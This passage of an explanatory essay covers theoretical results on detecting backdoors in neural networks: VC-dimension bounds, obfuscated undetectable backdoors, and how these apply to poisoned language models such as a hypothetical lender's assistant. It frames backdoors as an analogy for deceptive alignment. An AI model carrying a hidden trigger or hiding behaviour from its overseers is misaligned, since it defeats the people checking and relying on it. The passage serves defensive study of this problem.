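It is difficult for the defender to learn the function well enough from so few answers. In the proof, the defender's chance of failure is at most roughly 15εd. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 1.5% if d is 1,000, but if d is 100,000 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts d, the VC dimension, close to the number of parameters for a neural network, which is in the billions for most of the language models discussed here. Networks often learn better than such bounds predict, but a defence that relies on this is supported by experience rather than by the theorem.

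The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions. Sometimes defence is easier than learning, as with decision trees, which compute an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the inputs are random, each question halves the number that continue along a path, so only about one in a million reaches the end of a path of 20 questions. A backdoor that changes very few answers therefore tends to lie at the end of a long path, and the defender can check for it by counting the questions on the path the input took. This defence examines how the model computed its answer and needs no other inputs.

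If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defence works for every program. An attacker can then hide a backdoor in a general circuit so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

### What this means for poisoned language models

None of these theorems shows that a backdoor from ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. Someone who plants web pages doesn't choose the model's random numbers, design its architecture or insert a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser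 sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how networks work.

The positive theorem doesn't protect the lender either, because it requires a random trigger and the attacker chose "tin harbour almanac". A backdoor triggered by a subject could also change too many answers for the theorem to be useful. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions a certain politician, ε could be as high as 0.0001, and the bound would guarantee nothing even for a VC dimension of 1,000.

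The black-box theorem applies more directly when a company supplies a finished model that customers can only query. The lender's assistant either approves or refuses, so it counts as a classifier here. If one-way functions exist, no feasible number of test applications could rule out a backdoor that the supplier deliberately built in, even if the lender could also query a clean copy.

Information about how the supplier made the model could change that. In the circuit that Christiano and colleagues constructed, a defender with the attacker's original secret key could easily recognise the trigger. ARC suggests that records of the training process might similarly make detection feasible when the finished model alone does not. If the base model was poisoned, the most useful record would be the pretraining data, which contains the documents that introduced the backdoor.
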